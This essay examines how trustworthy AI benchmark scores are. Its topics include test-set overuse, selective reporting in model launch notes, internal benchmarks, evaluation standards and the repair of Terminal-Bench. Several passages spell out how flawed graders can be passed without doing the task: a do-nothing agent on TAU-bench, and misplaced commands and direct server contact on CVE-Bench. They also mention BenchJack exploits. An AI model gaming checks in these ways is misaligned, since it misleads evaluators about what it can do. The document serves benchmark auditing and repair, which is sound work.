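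Both sides have a commercial interest. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the service's annualised revenue reached $30 million by December 2025 and had more than tripled by June 2026. When Arena launched the service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method, "with no preferential treatment" (LMArena, *New Product*).

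### How repeated tuning wears out a test set

A developer can also inflate a score gradually by changing the agent's prompt, rerunning the benchmark and keeping the change if the score rises. Some of these changes will have helped only by chance, or only on those particular tasks. After a hundred rounds, the agent may do noticeably better on the benchmark than on similar tasks, even though neither the agent nor the developer has seen an answer.

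In an extreme case, a developer can score well on a test without knowing any of the answers. Suppose the test has 500 true-or-false questions, and the developer can submit as many answer sheets as it likes and see the total score for each. It submits 500 random sheets, which typically score about 1.8 percentage points above or below 50%. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so all of the sheets are now slightly better than guessing. For each question, it then takes the answer that most of the sheets give. This combined sheet will score about 79% on the test, because each of the 500 scores provided a little information about the answers. On new questions, the developer would still be guessing and would score about 50%.

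The classical theory of test sets works well if the developer fixes all its submissions in advance. For *k* submissions and *n* independent tasks, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within this distance of the true rate:

largest error = √(ln(2*k* / 0.05) / (2*n*))

With 500 tasks, the bound is 7.7 points for ten submissions and only 10.3 points for 1,000. Typical errors are much smaller. But the bound doesn't hold if the developer looks at each score before deciding what to submit next, as the combined answer sheet shows. The test can then safely handle far fewer submissions.

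One defence is to add a little random noise to each score, so that the developer can't learn from tiny differences. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that this allows quadratically more submissions in the worst case. If exact scores were safe for 100 submissions, noisy ones could be safe for roughly 10,000. The paper also cites an argument by Blum and Hardt that the danger is smaller if developers check only whether they have beaten their previous best. The developer in the example above would then learn almost nothing from most of its 500 sheets.

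### Does the evidence from image recognition apply to agents?

Researchers had tuned image-recognition models on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade, so there was reason to expect that overuse had badly inflated the scores. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked this by making new test sets with the original procedures. Accuracy fell, but the models that did better on the old tests generally still did better on the new ones. Each point of improvement on an old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

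If overuse had caused the fall, newer models should have dropped the most, because their makers had had more time to adapt to the tests. They dropped less, and the researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had found no sign of overfitting from tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set, but left open whether this held for other tasks, such as language modelling. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, is that the models resemble each other. If two models make mostly the same mistakes, the second one's score adds little information to the first one's.

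This is less reassuring for coding agents. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 0.2 points. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4.2 points, and developers who pick the best of several results can gain far more from luck. They can also read the transcript of every failure and add an instruction that prevents it, so they learn much more from each run than its score.

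Singh and colleagues found some evidence that language models can adapt to one kind of test without improving much elsewhere. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that ratings from human voters would rise as much. This seems right, but coding benchmarks are also fixed and often no larger than ArenaHard.

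Models may keep the same ranking even when their scores fall on a new version of a benchmark. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. For the September 2026 launch described in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also built a new version from 20 flaws from the previous three months, because models might have been trained on the older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Astra stayed ahead, but comparing two models with such different scores is a weak test of whether rankings hold. We also can't tell how much of the drop is due to harder tasks, since OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully.

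### Choices in the footnotes

Some of the 17 footnotes in the same release note change how one should read the scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% because of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Compared with the higher score, GPT-6 Astra did about three and a half times as well as its predecessor, rather than seven times as well, as in the table.

According to a line above the footnotes, the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the highest from any reasoning setting. If a company tries five settings that work equally well, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. If higher effort really does help, the score is accurate for the setting that produced it, but customers who choose a cheaper setting will get worse results.

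On FrontierCode, GPT-6 Astra received an extra instruction to write "clean, mergeable code" and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says that this resembles the instructions in its coding product, Codex, and that it didn't optimise the instruction for the test. The score is therefore relevant to Codex users, but it may overstate how well the model performs without such an instruction.

Companies can also raise a score by allowing more attempts or more computing. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, and OpenAI reports both results. A table in R&D World (2026) shows the effect of extra computing on BrowseComp, a web research test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% with several agents working together. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%, so a company that published only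 Claude's higher score could claim a 4-point lead that came from running more agents.

Dropped tasks are harder to notice. Claude Fable models refuse some requests related to biology or hacking, and an evaluator can then pass the task to another model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI pointed out that Claude Fable 5.2's leaderboard result on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, excluded nine such tasks.

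Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on the treatment of tasks where fallback models helped. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they helped in 23 of 267 cases. The score was 85.0% with their help and 79.0% if those cases counted as failures. These figures imply that 16 of the 23 succeeded, and that excluding all 23 would have given 86.5%. The 85.0% figure is the most useful to a customer who will use the same fallbacks, but only the 79.0% figure measures what Claude Fable 5.1 did by itself.

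Footnotes can also show that a company has been careful. In its April 2026 release note for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports the average of five attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, not the best. It also raised the older Claude Opus 4.6's score on the security test CyberGym from 66.6 to 73.8, because it had since found better scaffold settings. If it had used those settings only for the new model, about 7 points of the apparent progress would have come from the scaffold.

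In another footnote to that release note, Anthropic reports that its checks flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised, and that the new model's lead over the old one "holds" without them. But it doesn't give the number of flagged problems or either model's score on the rest.

### Internal benchmarks

Footnotes don't help readers much when nobody outside the company can see the test. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes internal tests of design, data science and moving databases. On the database tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9%, against 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's release note for Claude Opus 4.7 includes a chart from an internal coding evaluation. Ganhotra mentions that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2.5 model with a score on its own CursorBench.

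Companies also quote results from their customers' private tests. In Anthropic's release note, one customer reports a 13% improvement on a benchmark of 93 tasks. A customer who found no improvement is unlikely to appear in a launch announcement, so these quotes are weak evidence even if each is true.

Developers have good reasons for testing internally. They can write tasks about recent events, as OpenAI did with its new version of ExploitBench, and replace them when they become outdated. They also know what their customers ask for, which may be more like moving a database than fixing an old bug in Django. Publishing the tasks would spoil them, because other companies could train on them. Since about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, a company could reasonably trust its own test more.

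These arguments support using internal tests more than they support advertising with them. A company probably runs its internal tests more often than any others while developing a model, so they may become unreliable soonest. It can also decide which results to publish after seeing them. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one on any of ten internal benchmarks, and the standard error of each comparison is 3 points. On average, the most favourable benchmark will still show a gain of 4.6 points.

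Readers can notice when a public benchmark result is missing, or look for it elsewhere. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes some results that trail a competitor's, such as 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. But nobody outside the company can know which internal results are missing. A company could prevent this kind of selection by reporting the same internal tests at every launch, including those on which the new model did worse. It could do this without publishing the tasks.

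## What should a benchmark's makers check and publish?

Even if a company reported the same internal tests at every launch, its customers would still need to know how the tests' makers checked the tasks and the grader, and what they found. Since 2024, researchers and a US government agency have proposed several standards for these checks and for reporting them.

### What four standards require

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria, based on a literature review and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Makers should, for example, define the ability they want to test, report how well people and random guessing do, supply a script that reproduces their results, and give users a way to report faults. The paperScores 24 benchmarks on each criterion, with a maximum of 15. The averages were 10.8 for design and 6.2 for implementation,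 which includes working code and scripts. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and 14 had neither repeated runs nor any estimate of uncertainty.

These criteria are a better guide to whether a benchmark is usable than to whether its verdicts are right. They all have equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as validating the grader. Reuel and colleagues also left out whether a benchmark measures the ability it claims to, because judging this would take experts in each field.

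*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the tasks and the grading. The first part of its Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Makers have to keep the answers out of the agent's reach, clear anything left over from the previous task, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. The second part covers whether the grader passes work if and only if that work completes the task. Makers who use a model judge, for instance, need evidence that it agrees with people and resists manipulation. The last part covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and the effects of known faults. The checklist has little on maintenance after release.

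NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance, in January 2026. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and covers how to set objectives, choose and run a benchmark, and analyse and report the results. It therefore helps people who use benchmarks more than people who build them. The comment period ended on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared.

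NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left agents out of its best-practice guide and referred readers to other documents, including the draft of AI 800-2. The final version of AI 800-2 may be broader than the draft. In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective alongside accuracy.

Ganhotra wants his audit trail to accompany a score wherever it appears, including when the benchmark is a company's own. His main complaint about OpenAI's two audits is that OpenAI published the share of faulty tasks but not which tasks they were. With a list of the faulty tasks and a model's result on each task, anyone could calculate the model's exact score on the sound tasks instead of a wide range. But his rule requires only disclosure, so a benchmark full of faults would satisfy it as long as the makers admitted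 them.

BetterBench, the checklist and Ganhotra's proposal all require makers to guard against leaked answers and to report uncertainty. The checklist is the most useful for makers because they can test many of its items.

### What the checklist found

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults that let agents take shortcuts or made tasks impossible, and seven had graders that could produce wrong results. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and the makers of eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

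The simplest example is TAU-bench Airline, the flight-booking benchmark. In 38% of its tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks that the database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks and scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent using GPT-4o. In another 2% of the tasks, the grader only checks for certain text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

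KernelBench measures whether models can write correct programs for graphics chips. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the data's shape or memory layout. As a result, they overstated the share of correct programs in one AI-written collection by about 31 percentage points.

Faults can also make scores too low. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks (28%) in its section on the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. That figure is best treated as an upper limit, because the agent would lose that much only if it could otherwise have solved all 13 broken tasks.

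The best evidence comes from CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites, where the researchers compared results before and after repairs. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and learns the contents from the delays. The grader only checked whether a pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command where it would never run. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. Another attack required the agent to make the website contact a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting the server directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points. Overall, the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 points.

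These results show that looking for faults can change scores a lot. But nobody compared this checklist with an equally thorough review that didn't use one, so we don't know whether it finds more faults than another approach would.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is the best-documented case of what happens to a carefully checked benchmark after release. Before version 2.0 came out, people and language models had reviewed its tasks, and its makers had tested whether agents could exploit the grading. Within months of the release, more than 50 user reports of faulty tasks were unresolved.

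*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to audit all 89 tasks. One agent collected the instructions, tests, records of earlier attempts and users' complaints. Another classified any fault and drafted a repair. A third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. The agents could only propose changes, and the maintainers decided which to accept.

The audit led to repairs in 28 tasks. In 16 of them, the instructions and the tests disagreed. For example, one task asked for a faster database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. Twelve tasks had broken because something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed, which the researchers call drift. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks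 had more than one kind of fault.

The maintainers released the repaired tasks as version 2.1, and the researchers ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points. Judging by the results for each task, the average rise was about 4 points, and five tasks account for more than 3 of those points. On one of the five, the success rate went from 5% to 80% after a change to the tests alone, so agents had probably been solving it already.

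Repairs can also lower scores. Success rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks, though some of the drops are small enough to be due to chance. The largest drop, from 53% to 37%, was in a task about fixing the layout of a document. Until the maintainers repaired the task, a broken environment had left the grader without the correct answer to compare with, and the grader had been accepting wrong answers.

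The ranking hardly changed between the two versions. The rank correlation was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), and no agent moved more than three places. This is reassuring about the broad order, but the agents differed widely in ability, and a change of a few points can't reverse a 20-point gap. Among closely matched agents, a shift of three places could move one from first to fourth. Some of the movement may also be chance, since the agents made new attempts at the tasks on each version.

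Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs didn't help the weakest agents, while Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places. Rankings on other benchmarks may be less stable. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that correcting faults in SWE-bench Verified changed about 24% of its leaderboard rankings.

Benchmark makers can often repair a task in more than one way. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, had already published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which repaired 11 tasks whose instructions and tests disagreed. Z.ai usually changed the instructions to state what the tests required, whereas the version 2.1 maintainers more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Stating the requirement is fair to the agent but can give away part of the answer. Loosening the test keeps the task as hard as its author intended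 but may let some wrong answers pass. Scores on the two corrected versions therefore aren't comparable.

### What a new version does to old scores

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Two were too easy, as all the latest models solved them in all five attempts. Models refused another two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. The maintainers also recalibrated the time and memory for the tasks.

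From this version on, the version number tells evaluators what to do with old results:

- **First number (4.0.0 to 5.0.0): run again.** The maintainers have changed something the agent works with, such as the tasks, instructions, tools or memory.
- **Second number (4.0.0 to 4.1.0): grade again.** Only the grader has changed, so evaluators can apply the new one to saved work.
- **Third number (4.0.0 to 4.0.1): keep the old results.** The change shouldn't affect scores, for example because it only corrects the documentation.

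Under this scheme, version 2.1 would have been numbered 3.0, because it changed instructions and memory limits. Anyone who thought it was a minor update because of its number could have mistaken a gain of several points from repairs to the benchmark for progress by the models.

The maintainers include changes that pin a package to one version in the third category. But if the package had already changed before it was pinned, some of the old results came from a working version of the task and others from a broken one, so keeping them all would be a mistake.

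Removing easy tasks makes comparisons over time harder. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and its makers remove 20 that every current model solves. A current model that had solved 70 tasks now solves 50 out of 80, so its score falls from 70% to 62.5%, although the model is no worse. An older model that had solved 40 tasks, including ten of the removed ones, falls from 40% to 37.5%. The measured progress between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 25.

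The gap between two current models grows. If the second one had solved 60 tasks, its score would fall to 50%, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 12.5. Removing easy tasks therefore helps a benchmark separate the latest models, but makes it worse at showing how much models have improved over time.

When two models were tested on different versions of a benchmark, the best way to compare them is to run the older model on the new version, but the company may have withdrawn it. Otherwise, evaluators can compare the models on the tasks that didn't change, if they have results for each task. Only 61 tasks stayed the same between versions 2.0 and 2.1, and with so few, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points.

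### Checks before release

Makers can save a lot of work by doing the easiest checks first. The easiest is to run the reference solution, which should pass every time in a fresh copy of the environment. If it doesn't, the task is broken and isn't worth testing agents on. The task should also allow more memory and time than the solution uses. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues aimed to give tasks whose memory or time limits had been too tight at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests used.

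Makers should rerun the reference solutions after release because this check also finds drift. Buchanan and colleagues' cheaper AI auditors agreed poorly about which tasks had drifted (kappas of 0.21 to 0.41), but every drift fault made the task's reference solution fail.

The next check is to submit an empty answer, which must fail. This takes almost no effort and would have exposed the problem in TAU-bench immediately. Makers can also submit the unchanged starting files, a list of every possible answer, and some plausible wrong solutions. If the correct response is to change nothing, the grader has to require something else, such as a message telling the customer that the ticket isn't refundable.

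The benchmark's makers must then check that the tests accept a variety of correct solutions, because the reference solution can't reveal tests that are too strict. People or agents who haven't seen the reference solution should write these solutions, preferably using different approaches.

People should also attempt the tasks, with the same instructions, tools and limits as the agents. If someone who knows the field thinks they have finished a task but their work fails the tests, the instructions probably left something out. Their attempt also shows how long the task takes and whether it is possible. A success rate of zero can come from a faulty task as well as a hard one. Agents never passed three of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but after repairs they passed them in 7%, 23% and 53% of attempts. A person's failure is harder to interpret than a success, because they may lack the right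 experience.

Finally, the makers should run several agents and read the failed attempts to find out whether the agent, the tests or the environment was at fault. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, about 27% of attempts ended in technical errors such as crashes and lost connections, which the researchers excluded from their analysis of failures. More than half of the remaining failures on version 2.1 were timeouts.

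Makers should also read through suspicious successes. Zhu and colleagues found the unprotected server in CVE-Bench because agents consistently succeeded at that attack. They recommend looking for both hard tasks that agents always pass and easy tasks that agents always fail. After any repair, makers should test the reference solution and the empty answer again, because fixing one fault can introduce another.

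### How well does Terminal-Bench 4.0 meet these requirements?

Terminal-Bench is more open than most benchmarks, so it is a good one to check against these requirements. The table is based on the version 4.0 announcement and Buchanan and colleagues' account of how the maintainers now review tasks.

| Requirement | What the public record shows | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution passes | The maintainers have made audits of this kind part of their task reviews | Whether every current task passes repeatedly |
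| Empty answer fails | The announcement has no result for this | The success rate of an agent that does nothing |
| Varied correct solutions pass | The maintainers fixed 19 tasks after users' reports and their own test runs | How often the other tests reject correct work |
| People attempt the tasks | The announcement has no human scores or times | Whether the tasks that agents fail are hard or faulty |
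| Makers read the failures | The maintainers sorted reported faults into real ones and false alarms, in public | How many failures nobody has reported or read |
| Answers stay out of training data | The maintainers removed two tasks with public solutions | Whether models have trained on the remaining tasks, which are public |

The record is strongest on maintenance, since a reader can find out what changed, why, and whether an old score still counts. It is weaker on how many faults remain. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks, which shows that they respond to problems but not how many they have missed. They could estimate the number of remaining faults by having experts check a random sample of the tasks that nobody has complained about.

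Readers can fill some of these gaps themselves, because the tasks are public and anyone can run the reference solutions or submit empty answers. Cheating is a more serious worry. BenchJack's exploits worked on an earlier version, and it's unclear from the announcement of version 4.0 whether they still work.

The maintainers also disclose that OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI help pay for the leaderboard's test runs. These companies have an interest in the results, but the public run data make favouritism easier to detect.

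A benchmark's makers can't control how others quote its scores, even if they document it well. A "Terminal-Bench" score in a launch announcement is hard to interpret without a version number, because repairs alone changed some agents' scores by up to 12 points between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

### Objections

Reuel and colleagues admit that some of their criteria, such as involving experts in the field, could burden institutions with less money and fewer connections. Small teams might stop making benchmarks, or make them only on subjects where experts are easy to find.

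Skipping the checks shifts the burden to everyone who uses the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues report that in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that needed repair, 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts went to work that version 2.1 accepts as solvable. Some checks take very little work. A team that doesn't have the resources for human attempts at every task can still submit empty answers to all of them and have experts attempt a random sample.

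AI auditors can reduce the cost further, but they miss some faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues' system flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers finally repaired, and missed the other eight. That is a precision of 57% and a recall of 71%. Even these figures may overstate the system's accuracy, because it had helped to produce the list of 28.

The researchers then tried it on 34 tasks from another benchmark, Harbor-Index, while people reviewed all 34 by hand. The reviewers confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 tasks it flagged and found others it had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. It makes sense to use such a system to decide which tasks people read first, but reading only the flagged ones would leave some faults in place.

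A second objection is that makers certify their own benchmarks. They have little reason to publicise their mistakes, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that someone could raise a BetterBench score by meeting only the easy criteria. Outsiders can verify only some of the makers' claims. If the makers publish the tasks, anyone can confirm that the reference solution passes. But readers have to take a statement that "experts reviewed every task" largely on trust unless the makers also publish the experts' verdicts on each one.

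Outsiders can't check either kind of claim for a private benchmark, so they have to rely on an independent body. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that evaluates models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme will begin with models that handle both images and text, so it doesn't yet help anyone choosing a coding agent.

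The most serious objection to checklists is that they miss new kinds of fault. Zhu and colleagues compiled theirs from known problems, but new agents find solutions and shortcuts that nobody had thought of. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through unusually thorough checks and still needed repairs to nearly a third of its tasks. Changes after release caused the 12 cases of drift, so no earlier check could have found them.

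Makers should complete the checklist and keep checking the benchmark afterwards, because tasks can break as software and websites change. Freezing package versions prevents some of this drift, but it can't protect a task that depends on a live website. Makers can rerun the reference solutions on a schedule, publish the date of the last successful run, and read a sample of failures whenever a new generation of models arrives. If they can no longer do this, they should announce on the benchmark's official pages that they have retired it, as BetterBench advises.
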